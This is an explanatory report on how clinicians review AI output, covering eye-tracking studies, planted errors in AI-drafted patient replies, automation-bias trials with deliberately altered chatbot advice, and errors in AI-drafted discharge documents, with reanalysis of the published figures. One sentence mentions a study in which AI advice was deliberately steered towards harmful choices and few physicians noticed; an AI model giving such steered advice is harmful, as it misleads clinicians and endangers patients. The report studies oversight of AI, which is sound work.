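Less systematic reading isn't necessarily worse, because the measure describes the order in which readers look, not whether they miss a nodule. Marks that appear in a different place on each X-ray will draw the gaze along different routes, even if the reader then searches the rest of the lungs properly. That can't explain why reading stayed less systematic after the marks were gone. The novices may have lost a routine they were still learning, or become bored or more flexible by the third round.

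AI can also mislead experienced radiologists. The British breast screening readers had a median of 14 years' experience, but they missed many more of the cancers the AI had failed to mark when they read with it than when they read without it.

### Dentists who could switch the marks off

In *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems* (Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues, 2024), 22 dentists each looked for tooth decay on 20 X-rays, ten with AI available and ten without. When the AI was available, they could turn its coloured marks on and off, so they could also see the image without them.

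The dentists had the AI's marks switched on for about a quarter of the viewing time, with a range of 13% to 50%. On average, they first switched the marks on after 47 seconds, a little under halfway through. Castner and colleagues infer that most dentists inspected the X-ray themselves and then used the AI as a second reviewer, though nobody had told them to work in that order. Some design studies impose this order by showing AI output only after a first reading.

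Dentists took a median of 109 seconds per reading with AI and 87 seconds without it, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The time they spent looking at the software around the X-ray rose from 2.3 to 5.5 seconds with AI. They also looked back and forth between the X-ray and the AI's list of findings much more often. Their gaze moved from the list to the X-ray 912 times with AI, compared with 131 times without it, when that part of the screen was blank.

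Castner and colleagues treat these moves as interruptions and suggest placing the AI's findings closer to the X-ray. But dentists have to look back at the tooth to check a finding on the list, so a layout that removed the moves might save time or remove some of the checking. Gaze data alone can't distinguish these effects, and the researchers left accuracy out of this analysis. They cite their earlier report on the same trial, in which dentists with AI found more decay without raising more false alarms. That result covers all the AI's output together, so it doesn't show whether switching the marks off helped dentists catch the AI's mistakes.

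### Pharmacists comparing pills

Pharmacists check that the pills in a bottle match the prescription, and they increasingly do this from photographs. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 30 pharmacists each made 200 such checks on their own computers while a webcam tracked their eyes. For each check, they compared a photograph of the filled bottle with a reference photograph of the correct pill on the same screen, then accepted or rejected the match.

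In half of the checks, an AI system also assessed the imprint, colour, shape and score (the groove for splitting a tablet), and showed a tick or a cross for each. Half of the pharmacists also saw a chart of the AI's certainty, based on 50 runs of the model.

The AI's ticks, crosses and charts received 19% to 26% of all fixations. Pharmacists still looked most at the photograph of the filled bottle and made no fewer fixations on it. When the AI's advice was wrong, they spent longer looking at both photographs. The intensive care doctors at Imperial College, who had already chosen a dose, did not re-examine the evidence in this way.

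Another explanation is that the pills were harder to tell apart. The advice was wrong where the real model had made a mistake. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, a later experiment with the same type of AI, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) found that 93% of the AI's wrong predictions involved pills of the same colour and shape. Such pairs would take anyone longer to compare. Tsai and colleagues used different medications for the checks without AI, so we can't tell how long the same photographs would have taken without it.

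The pharmacists also saw far more AI mistakes than they would at work, because the researchers selected cases so that the AI was wrong 21% of the time, compared with about 1.5% normally. With only one or two wrong suggestions in every 100 checks, a pharmacist might well look less carefully at the photographs. The chart of the AI's certainty also increased the time pharmacists spent on the photographs. Tsai and colleagues regard this as a possible burden, but it could equally be what a hospital wants from a safety check.

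### Judging how wrong the machine is

Surgeons sometimes rely on software that aligns a 3D scan taken before an operation with X-rays taken during it. The software can't detect when the alignment is wrong, so a person has to judge it by eye. In *Misjudging the Machine*, Cho, Taylor and Unberath studied whether gaze could show when that judgement was likely to be poor. Their participants had some background in medical imaging or image processing but did not have to be surgeons.

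The researchers simulated alignments with errors of known size and drew the outline of the 3D scan on the X-ray. Depending on the version, participants saw the outline alone, with circles around areas that might not match, or with arrows suggesting where parts of the outline should go. For each image, the researchers compared the participant's judgement of the error with the true error, and gave more weight to fixations on areas where the scan and the X-ray matched badly.

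People who looked more often at the badly matched areas judged the error more accurately. The highest fixation count, compared with the lowest, was associated with a 0.22 reduction in the inaccuracy of their judgments (p = 0.016). Total fixation time gave almost the same result (p = 0.022). There was no clear relationship between accuracy and how widely people spread their gaze or how unpredictably it moved between areas.

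Looking in the right place may have helped people judge the error. But an obvious misalignment may have both attracted the eye and been easy to judge, in which case the extra looking did little to help. The evidence is also weak, because the researchers tested four gaze measures and neither of the two positive results would pass a standard correction for that many tests, which requires p below 0.0125.

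Cho and colleagues hope that gaze data could eventually be used to warn a surgical team when someone's judgement of the software is unreliable. Such a warning would need a tracker that works for nearly everyone, but the researchers had to exclude 12 of their 22 participants after tracking failed, often because the participants had moved or wore glasses.

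## Primary care doctors checking AI-drafted replies to patients

In many health systems, patients can message their doctor through an online portal, and AI systems draft replies for the doctor to edit and send. A draft doesn't mark which part needs attention, as a box on a mammogram does, but it is usually short enough to read in full. Doctors still have little time, because primary care physicians receive almost 50 messages a day, according to studies cited by Biro and Ratwani in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*.

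### Eighteen drafts, four with errors

In an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 practising primary care physicians 18 made-up patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to review, edit and "send". The physicians came from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area. Four drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether these remained in the replies the physicians sent. They did not track the physicians' gaze.

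One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

| Error in the draft | Physicians who fixed it (of 20) | What could reveal the error |
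|---|---|---|
| Misspelled medicine name | about 7 | Knowing the correct name |
| Outdated vaccination advice | about 7 | Knowing the current guidance |
| Possible blood clot not treated as urgent | about 7 | Symptoms in the patient's message |
| Ketoacidosis taken for a stomach virus | 5 | Symptoms in the message about the child |

The figure of five comes from Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The other three figures are estimates based on two sources. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 physicians did not adequately deal with each error, and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that the physicians missed 66.6% of the errors on average. If 15 missed the ketoacidosis, about 13 must have missed each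 of the others. With only 20 physicians, the difference between five and seven could easily be chance, so the results don't show which error was hardest to catch.

Only one of the 20 physicians fixed all four errors, so the other 19 each sent at least one faulty reply. That sounds worse than the average miss rate of two thirds, partly because a physician is more likely to miss at least one error when the researchers include more of them. A physician who catches 80% of errors would catch all four only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. The average miss rate is therefore a better measure of how well these physicians checked.

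In the survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 80% that they reduced mental workload, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. At least 14 of the 15 physicians who considered the drafts safe had just sent a faulty one.

Biro and Ratwani suggest several reasons for the misses. Physicians may monitor a system less closely when it is usually right, or be less critical of a draft that matches what they expected. Once they have seen a plausible answer, they may also find it harder to think of another. Overworked physicians may be especially likely to rely on the AI. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also had no group that wrote replies without drafts, so it can't rule out that some physicians would have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach virus without AI.

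### What an edit shows about attention

For each faulty draft, 7 to 9 of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent it without changing a word. Since 13 to 15 missed the error in each draft, at least four must have edited the draft and still left the error in. Across all four drafts, the physicians edited between 46 and 50 of the 80 copies they reviewed. Almost half of the edited copies (20 to 24) still contained the error, so an edit was not a reliable sign of careful review. Some of these edits may have partly fixed the problem, since the researchers also counted errors that were insufficiently addressed.

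Much editing also has little to do with safety. Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of how physicians change AI drafts. Messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, but scheduling edits were so frequent that they took the most time in total. A physician who corrects an appointment time in a draft may still not have read what it says about medicine.

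An unedited draft is even harder to interpret. The physician may have skipped the faulty sentence (a failure of looking), read and believed it (a failure of recognising), or noticed the problem and left it (a failure of correcting). For the misspelled medicine, a good gaze recording could show which physicians never looked at the name, but not which of the others noticed the error.

The drafts about the blood clot and the ketoacidosis left out urgent advice, so the symptoms in the patient's message would have been the most useful place to record gaze. A physician who had not read the symptoms might need more time, or a layout that keeps the message next to the draft. One who had read them carefully and still sent the reply would need help with the diagnosis. Biro and Ratwani suggest that software could highlight critical text such as medicine names. This could help physicians notice the misspelling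 but not the missing advice, because software can't highlight text that isn't in the draft.

### Nine ophthalmologists and 144 questions

Some doctors notice things they disagree with in a draft and leave them in. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. The doctors wrote some answers from scratch and edited drafts by the AI model GPT-4o for others. For the rest, they could change the draft only by giving the model instructions. Three different doctors answered each question, one by each method, which made 432 answers. Other doctors in the study then rated the answers without knowing which method had been used.

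One doctor saw a draft that told patients they could wash their hair in the shower or bath a week after surgery. The doctor would have said two weeks but left the advice in because it was "not completely wrong". Others said they sometimes skipped small corrections when a draft seemed good enough. An edit log would record these drafts as accepted, and a gaze recording would show only that the doctor had read them. The researchers learned of the disagreements from group discussions.

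| | Writing from scratch | Editing the draft | Instructing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52 s | 28 s | 46 s |
| Drafts changed | – | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Average time if changed | – | 50 s | 85 s |
| Average time if unchanged | – | 21 s | 25 s |
| Average length of final answer | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
| Answers rated harmful | 14 of 144 | 7 of 144 | 5 of 144 |

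The times for unchanged drafts are calculated from the other figures. By these figures, drafts saved time only when doctors left them unchanged. Editing a draft took about as long as writing an answer, and instructing the model took much longer. Busy doctors therefore have a reason to leave a draft unchanged when they disagree with it only slightly.

Even so, the doctors probably had time to read the drafts they didn't change. A draft of about 350 characters has roughly 60 words, which take 15 seconds to read at ordinary speed. The doctors spent an average of 21 to 25 seconds on each unchanged draft, which leaves a little time to read the patient's question too. Because these are averages, doctors could have approved some drafts in a few seconds, but widespread skipping seems unlikely.

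Across both draft conditions, Sharma and colleagues counted 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content, and 9 changes to wording or structure. Corrections made up about a fifth of the changes, but some were important. One draft wrongly told patients that no needle goes into the eye during cataract surgery. Another advised fasting for six hours, which suits general anaesthesia, but cataract patients usually have a local anaesthetic. The doctor who corrected that draft said two hours was enough.

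The researchers describe adapting drafts to local practice as a dominant form of editing. Doctors changed dollars to rupees, changed the named surgical technique to one more common locally, and added advice to avoid dust and sunlight. These changes appear under all four types of edit, so the counts don't show how common they were. Many could have been avoided if the researchers had told the model that the patients were in India. A high edit rate may therefore reflect drafts that suited the hospital poorly rather than vigilant doctors.

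The researchers planted no errors, so the study doesn't show how many mistakes in the drafts the doctors missed. The harm ratings are a partial substitute. They cover whole answers, so a harmful statement could have come from the model or the doctor. But they do allow a comparison with unaided doctors, which Biro and colleagues lacked, and answers based on drafts scored better. One answer the researchers cite as low in accuracy and high in harm told a patient to resume daily activities after surgery, with no restrictions. Short answers like that leave out warnings that a longer draft would probably include. However, these were general questions with standard answers, and none required a doctor to recognise an emergency from a particular patient's symptoms.

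Giving instructions also introduced a new kind of mistake. In five cases, the model did not carry out an instruction as the doctor intended. For example, when asked to remove the third sentence, it removed the second. The software highlighted every change, which helped doctors notice and undo these mistakes, but they had to check the revision as well as the draft.

### How drafts differ from what clinicians write

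The ophthalmologists changed only about a quarter of the drafts when they could edit them directly. The unchanged drafts didn't necessarily match what they would have written, because the answers they wrote themselves were about a quarter as long as those they sent after editing. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much drafts differ from what clinicians would write in primary care, using messages from a rural US health system.

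Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) evaluated AI drafts for about 700 messages, 100 of them partly synthetic. It describes the work as an analysis of 146,000 conversations, but the researchers set aside 144,000 of those to train models. The hospital did not allow the researchers to use their models on live messages, so no clinician edited these drafts while caring for patients. A language model compared each draft with a clinician's reply and estimated what the clinician would have had to add or delete.

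The researchers combined two measures. Precision, P, is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall, R, is the share of the clinician's own reply that the draft already covers:

edit score = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

If a draft has ten sentences, the clinician's own reply has five, and two match, then P is 0.2, R is 0.4 and the score is 0.27. The best commercial model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra guidance on what to include, scored 0.26, with similar values of P and R. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret that score as about a quarter fewer edits.

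The saving is smaller than it sounds. In the example, the clinician deletes eight of the draft's ten sentences and writes three new ones. Those 11 changes are 27% fewer than the 15 needed to delete the whole draft and write the whole reply. But a clinician who starts with a blank page writes only five sentences, so the draft saves writing two sentences but requires reading ten and deleting eight.

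A draft can also score low without being wrong. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the average score was 0.24. Clinicians evidently answer the same message in very different ways, and most of the estimated edits could reflect preference. The ophthalmologists' behaviour suggests that doctors would not make many of these edits.

The differences in content matter more for safety. Models given no special guidance assessed the patient's condition in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. They recommended tests or treatment in 82% of drafts, compared with 19% of replies, but included questions about symptoms in only 2%, compared with 36%. In one Dartmouth example, a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the drug might require some change in diet, while the physician asked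 whether she could be pregnant. A doctor checking the draft could approve it because everything in it was reasonable, and never think to ask about pregnancy.

Busy clinicians don't often ask such questions either. The 36% is an average that includes replies by paid clinicians, who had plenty of time and a separate box to fill in for each kind of content, including questions. Only 5% of the 300 replies that clinicians had sent to patients through the portal included a question about symptoms. The drafts therefore had such questions almost as often as clinicians' usual replies, though far less often than clinicians would ideally ask them. The percentages for drafts also come from three small models, and newer or larger ones may include more questions. Describing the desired kinds of content in the prompt raised the share of drafts with symptom questions from 2% to 26%.

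### Simulated messages and real ones

The physicians in the experiment by Biro and colleagues may have checked less carefully than they would at work, because no patient could come to harm. But knowing that researchers would examine their replies, and not having to fit the task between appointments, may have made them more careful. It is unclear which effect was larger.

The physicians in the experiment were also told to work from the drafts, while doctors in practice can usually ignore a draft and start with a blank reply. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses to patient messages* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found average usage rates of no more than 20% across early pilots. In one pilot, clinicians used 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports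 a similar usage rate, 19.4%, among 75 health professionals in New York. If clinicians discard the drafts that look bad, fewer errors reach patients than the experiment suggests. Discarding bad-looking drafts offers less protection when a draft with an error reads well, as the one about stomach viruses does.

Usage was higher at a hospital outside the English-speaking world, where clinicians chose to start from the AI draft for 58% of messages, according to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*. When they kept more than a tenth of a draft, they kept 86% of it on average. They finished these replies faster but took longer to start acting on a message after opening it, so they saved no time overall. They may have spent the extra time reading the drafts carefully.

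The share of faulty drafts was probably also higher than in practice. Four errors in 18 drafts is 22%. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* describes a study in which 7% of drafts by GPT-4, a model that is now several generations old, would have been unsafe if left unedited. Biro and colleagues point out that people watch a reliable system less closely, so doctors may miss an even larger share of errors when errors are rare. Whether patients are worse off depends on both figures:

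faulty replies sent = share of drafts with an error × share of errors missed

In the experiment, 22% of drafts contained errors and doctors missed 67% of these, which comes to about 15 faulty replies per 100 drafts. If 7% of drafts contained errors and the miss rate stayed the same, doctors would send about five faulty replies per 100. If only 1% contained errors, doctors could miss every one and still send only one faulty reply per 100. Becoming less vigilant can therefore cancel only part of the benefit of better drafts, as long as the remaining errors are no more dangerous.

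Review would then stop very few faulty replies. Suppose 1% of drafts contain an error and doctors miss 90% of those, a figure invented here because Biro and colleagues tested only one error rate. Doctors would have to check 1,000 drafts to stop one faulty reply, and a doctor who answers 50 messages a day from drafts would still send a faulty reply about every two days. To find out how much vigilance falls when errors are rarer, researchers would have to give similar doctors the same faulty drafts among different numbers of correct ones.

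## Physicians consulting a chatbot that gives wrong answers

Doctors also describe cases to chatbots and ask for possible diagnoses. A wrong answer might do less damage here than a wrong sentence in a draft letter, because doctors don't have to sign the answer and can ignore it or not ask at all. A randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026 tested this with physicians who had taken a course in judging AI output.

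### Forty-four physicians and six cases

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences led the trial, which ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to its preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their normal reference sources and, if they wished, read recommendations from GPT-4o. A random half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted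 the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the diagnosis they thought most likely, and up to three next steps. Each plausible diagnosis, correct finding and fully correct next step earned 1 point. Their choice of most likely diagnosis earned 18 points if it was the best answer, 9 if it was reasonable and 0 if it was wrong. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

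| Average score | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Most likely diagnosis only | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The often-quoted comparison of 76% with 90% comes from the second row, which reports the secondary outcome. Both figures are percentages of the available points, not of cases diagnosed correctly. A physician who named a reasonable second-best diagnosis in every case would score 50%.

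These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the second group had no errors. If physicians in that group did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, their average over all items on the altered ones was

2 × 73.3 − 84.9 = 61.7%,

a fall of about 23 points. If 30% of physicians never looked at the advice and were unaffected by it, the fall among those who did look was about 33 points.

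However, the trial had no group without a chatbot, so some of the fall in scores may come from the lack of correct help rather than from the wrong advice, as in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, suggests that the effect of missing help could be large. Physicians with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, compared with 71.4% for those who could also use a language model. The two trials scored diagnostic reasoning in similar ways, but their cases may have differed in difficulty. If the cases were about equally hard, physicians who read wrong advice in the later trial still did better than they would have done without a chatbot.

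*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) included a group that saw no AI explanations. Among the study's 111 novice medical students, misleading explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it.

### What counts as detecting an error

The Lahore trial measured diagnoses, so it doesn't show how many errors the physicians noticed. A study of junior clinicians, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026, counted the errors they detected. The clinicians worked through simulated encounters using medical information from GPT-4o. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that they detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations in it, and that 13% of the clinicians detected none.

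That 13% need not be a particularly careless group. If every clinician had the same 15.8% chance of catching each hallucination, and each faced 12 of them, the share who found none would be

(1 − 0.158)¹² = 0.13.

With many more than 12 hallucinations each, a figure of 13% would suggest that some clinicians were much worse at this than others.

Detection did not improve when the clinical stakes were higher. A clinician who doesn't suspect a sentence has no reason to check it, however much harm it could do. The primary care clinicians in the suicide screening study did search the record at length, but they had a specific worrying result to confirm. The encounters in the chatbot study were also simulated, so no patient was at risk even in the high-stakes ones. Ashoo reports no gaze or reading times from the chatbot study, and the 15.8% alone can't show how many of the hallucinations the clinicians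 read.

A study of general practice trainees in China measured something different, so its seemingly much better result, 55%, is not directly comparable. In *Integrating AI into clinical education*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer 386 questions from a mock examination for general practitioners. Experts found that 74 answers were wrong and that another 13 were right but had faulty explanations. The researchers then showed trainees a set of answers, half of them wrong, and asked them to mark each one as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The trainees sat together in groups so that they wouldn't look anything up.

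The median trainee accepted 86% of the right answers and 74% of the wrong ones. The 55% is the average of two shares, right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, so a trainee who accepted everything would have scored 50%. Trainees rejected only 26% of the wrong answers, which is the figure to compare with 15.8%. Colson and Ballard (2026), in *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education*, cite the 55% as the accuracy with which trainees identified hallucinations, which makes the trainees look about twice as good at it as they were.

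The trainees had an easier task in one respect, because the researchers asked them to judge every answer, so even rejecting answers at random would catch some errors. They rejected 14% of the right answers, and random rejection at that rate would have caught 14% of the wrong ones. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones added only 12 percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues began with 142 completed questionnaires but excluded five in which every verdict was right. Including them would have raised the average only from 55% to about 57%.

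The researchers also calculated sensitivity, written d′, which separates the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from a general readiness to accept or reject:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A person who can't tell right answers from wrong ones scores 0, and one who accepts 86% of right answers but only 14% of wrong ones scores about 2.2. The trainees' score, calculated from their median rates, is 1.08 − 0.64 = 0.44, close to the reported average of 0.39.

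Trainees gave the fewest correct verdicts on clinical cases, although they were more sceptical there. GPT-4o also did worst on those cases, where experts judged 44% of its answers fully correct. The researchers recorded response times but not gaze. Trainees who answered faster tended to be stricter, so a quick verdict didn't indicate easy acceptance.

Colson and Ballard also cite a study in which final-year medical students judged a median of 56% of AI responses correctly. That is almost the same figure, but it probably reflects better performance, because the students also had to give an accurate justification and couldn't score by guessing alone.

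### Not noticing and not knowing

A physician may fail to notice that a diagnosis is wrong because they accept it without much thought, or because they don't know enough medicine to spot the error. The Lahore trial can't distinguish between these causes because nobody recorded what the physicians thought before they read the advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians who work in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw an answer from an AI system that used Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model, along with the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported the system's answer, then kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

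The published counts are detailed enough to work out what happened in each situation.

| Physician's first answer | AI answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The AI was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physician ended with a wrong answer in 61 of them. In 44 of those 61 (72%), the physician had been wrong before seeing any advice. In the other 17, the physician switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Most of the uncorrected errors in this experiment were therefore ones the physician did not know enough to correct, at least without looking something up.

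The 17 reversals are still worrying because these physicians had known the right answer. They can't have skipped the evidence entirely, since they had to rate each cited passage before continuing. In 15 of the 17 cases, they had judged that at least one passage supported the wrong answer. Physicians who saw such support kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw none. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly vary the quality of the passages. Some wrong answers may have been more plausible than others, which could have made physicians more likely both to see support for them and to adopt them.

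Answering before seeing the chatbot's advice probably protected some of these physicians from its errors, as it may have protected the intensive care doctors at Imperial College. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians were more likely to defer to an AI suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement. The physicians in Lahore could open the advice at any point, so it may have led more of them away from an answer they would have reached alone.

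The results for junior clinicians and trainees probably have more to do with a lack of knowledge. A co-author quoted in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* says that people with the least medical knowledge were the most likely to be misled by wrong output from AI models that explain their answers. A lack of knowledge would also help explain why higher stakes made no difference to the junior clinicians. Higher stakes can make people try harder, but they still won't know the right dose of a drug they have never prescribed.

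Zhou and colleagues' "uncertain" option could have distinguished trainees who were unsure about a wrong answer from those who confidently accepted it. A trainee who is unsure can look the answer up or ask a senior colleague, while one who confidently accepts it will do neither. But the published acceptance and rejection rates add up to 100%, with no separate share for uncertain verdicts, so they don't show how often trainees were unsure.

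Knowledge may protect physicians less when someone designs the advice to mislead. In *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, Hudes describes a 2026 preprint in which very few of 225 physicians noticed that the AI advice had been deliberately steered towards harmful choices.

### Training as a safeguard

All 44 physicians in the Lahore trial had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They still did clearly worse when the advice contained errors, so such training is not enough to make wrong advice harmless.

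Ashoo also writes that the training, and access to standard medical resources, made no difference to automation bias. The trial can't show this, because every physician had both. They scored about 62% on the altered cases, but the trial didn't measure how physicians without the training or resources would have scored. Physicians who sign up for 20 hours of AI training may also be unusually keen on AI already, which could have made them more trusting of it than their colleagues.

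The related trials did not randomise training either. In the earlier one in Pakistan, all the physicians took a course before the researchers randomised access to the language model. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians, again all trained, saw recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1 with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The researchers randomised warning cues, which raised the average score by 7.6 points (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Trained physicians could evidently still improve, but how much the training had already helped them is unknown. No published trial appears to have compared trained with untrained physicians on the same wrong advice.

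Such a trial would also need to measure how often trainees reject right answers. If a course only made the general practice trainees more suspicious, d′ would stay at 0.44. They might then reject 30% of right answers instead of 14%, and about 47% of wrong answers instead of 26%. The course would look like a large success if the researchers counted only the errors caught. A course that taught trainees to tell right answers from wrong ones would raise d′.

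Whether catching more wrong answers justifies rejecting more right ones depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. GPT-4o got about 19% of the examination questions wrong. In 100 such answers, the trainees would reject about 5 of the 19 wrong answers and 11 of the 81 right ones before the imagined course, and about 9 wrong answers and 24 right ones after it. Rejecting an answer would mainly take extra time if the trainees then looked it up, but patients could be worse off if the trainees acted on their own first idea instead.

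Colson and Ballard propose teaching checking as a procedure rather than an attitude. The learner splits an AI response into separate claims, decides what kind of evidence each needs and how strong it must be, inspects that evidence, and records a decision. In their invented example, a response says that a guideline recommends "Drug X" for all adults with a condition, that the drug is safe in kidney disease, and that this patient should start it today. A guideline can confirm the first claim, but the second requires a drug reference and the third requires information about the patient. Checking the claims separately also stops the learner from trusting one because another was confirmed.

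The procedure would suit the errors in these studies, which appeared in fluent, mostly correct text. Colson and Ballard acknowledge that it requires time, a good source and enough medical knowledge to see which claims matter. They have not yet tested whether it helps learners find more errors than telling them to verify AI output does.

### Newer models and rarer errors

The Lahore trial, the junior-clinician study and the trainee study all used GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* checked 24 answers from each of five newer models. It found no hallucinations in the answers from GPT-5.4 Thinking, one each for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, five for Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and nine for DeepSeek-V3.2. Finding no hallucinations in 24 answers is still compatible with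 a true rate of up to about 12%, and general information for patients is easier to get right than a difficult case.

On harder tasks, the mistakes that remain may call for a different kind of checking. *RxEval* (2026), a test of how well language models recommend medication, gives examples of mistakes by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some, the model overlooked something stated in the patient's information, such as an allergy or a current drug. In others, it failed to draw a necessary conclusion, for instance that the laboratory values pointed to poor kidney function and the prescription needed adjusting. A recommendation that ignores an allergy can be good medicine for another patient, so a physician has to read the patient's record, not just think about the drug, to find the mistake.

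Many of the worst errors are omissions, such as the urgent advice missing from the draft replies that Biro and colleagues tested. In a Stanford study reported by PPC Land, a trade news site, 76.6% of the AI models' severely harmful errors were failures to recommend critical tests or treatments.

As with the draft replies, errors were probably far more common in these experiments than in practice, affecting half of the cases for one group in Lahore and half of the answers that the trainees judged. People who look for rare targets tend to answer "no" more often and so miss more of them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes this effect in work on classifying images of blood cells. If the same effect led the trainees to accept 95% of right chatbot answers, they would reject only about 11% of wrong ones, even though their ability to tell the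 two apart had not declined. This figure is calculated, not observed, and blood-cell images are very different from clinical text.

Better models could also make a physician's own knowledge less useful as a check, because the questions the models still get wrong are likely to be hard for people too. The dermatology experiment provides some evidence of this. Before they saw any advice, physicians were right in 73% of the decisions where the AI was right, but in only 52% of those where it was wrong.

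## Discharge documents drafted by AI in hospitals

The physicians in the chatbot experiments judged written cases about patients they had never met. A doctor who signs a discharge document has usually treated the patient, and so can check an AI draft against memory as well as the record. Memory may help much more with some kinds of mistakes than with others.

### A trial in a children's emergency department

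In October 2026, researchers posted a medRxiv preprint about a trial in one paediatric emergency department. They randomly assigned 153 children who were going home to have their discharge documents either assembled from standard templates, the usual method, or drafted by an open-weight language model on the hospital's own computers and reviewed by clinicians before signing. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results for the 117 cases analysed, 59 with template documents and 58 with AI drafts.

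Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts (83%). The drafts contained 22 hallucinations (unsupported additions) and 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded incorrectly.

| Error in the AI draft | Number | Corrected | Left in the signed document | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 16 | 27% |

With only 22 errors of each kind, the true rates could range from about 61% to 93% for additions and 13% to 48% for abbreviations. These ranges don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the model expanded the same abbreviation wrongly in ten drafts, ten misses might only show that the department tends to overlook that particular error.

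Clinicians corrected 24 of the 44 errors overall (55%), but this average depends heavily on the mix of errors. If the drafts had contained 40 additions and 4 wrong expansions, the same clinicians would have corrected about 77% without checking any more carefully.

The AI drafts made no clear difference to how well families' understanding matched the record at follow-up (difference between the two groups −0.01, 95% interval −0.12 to 0.10). None of the discrepancies in the 117 final records for physicians was rated seriously consequential.

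### Comparing the draft, the signed document and the record

To calculate catch rates like these, researchers must compare each fact across the AI's unedited draft, the document the clinician signed, and the patient's record. The invented examples below show what they can learn.

| Record | AI draft | Signed document | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ml of medicine | 10 ml | 5 ml | The clinician corrected an AI error |
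| 5 ml of medicine | 10 ml | 10 ml | The clinician missed an AI error |
| 5 ml of medicine | 5 ml | 10 ml | The clinician introduced an error |
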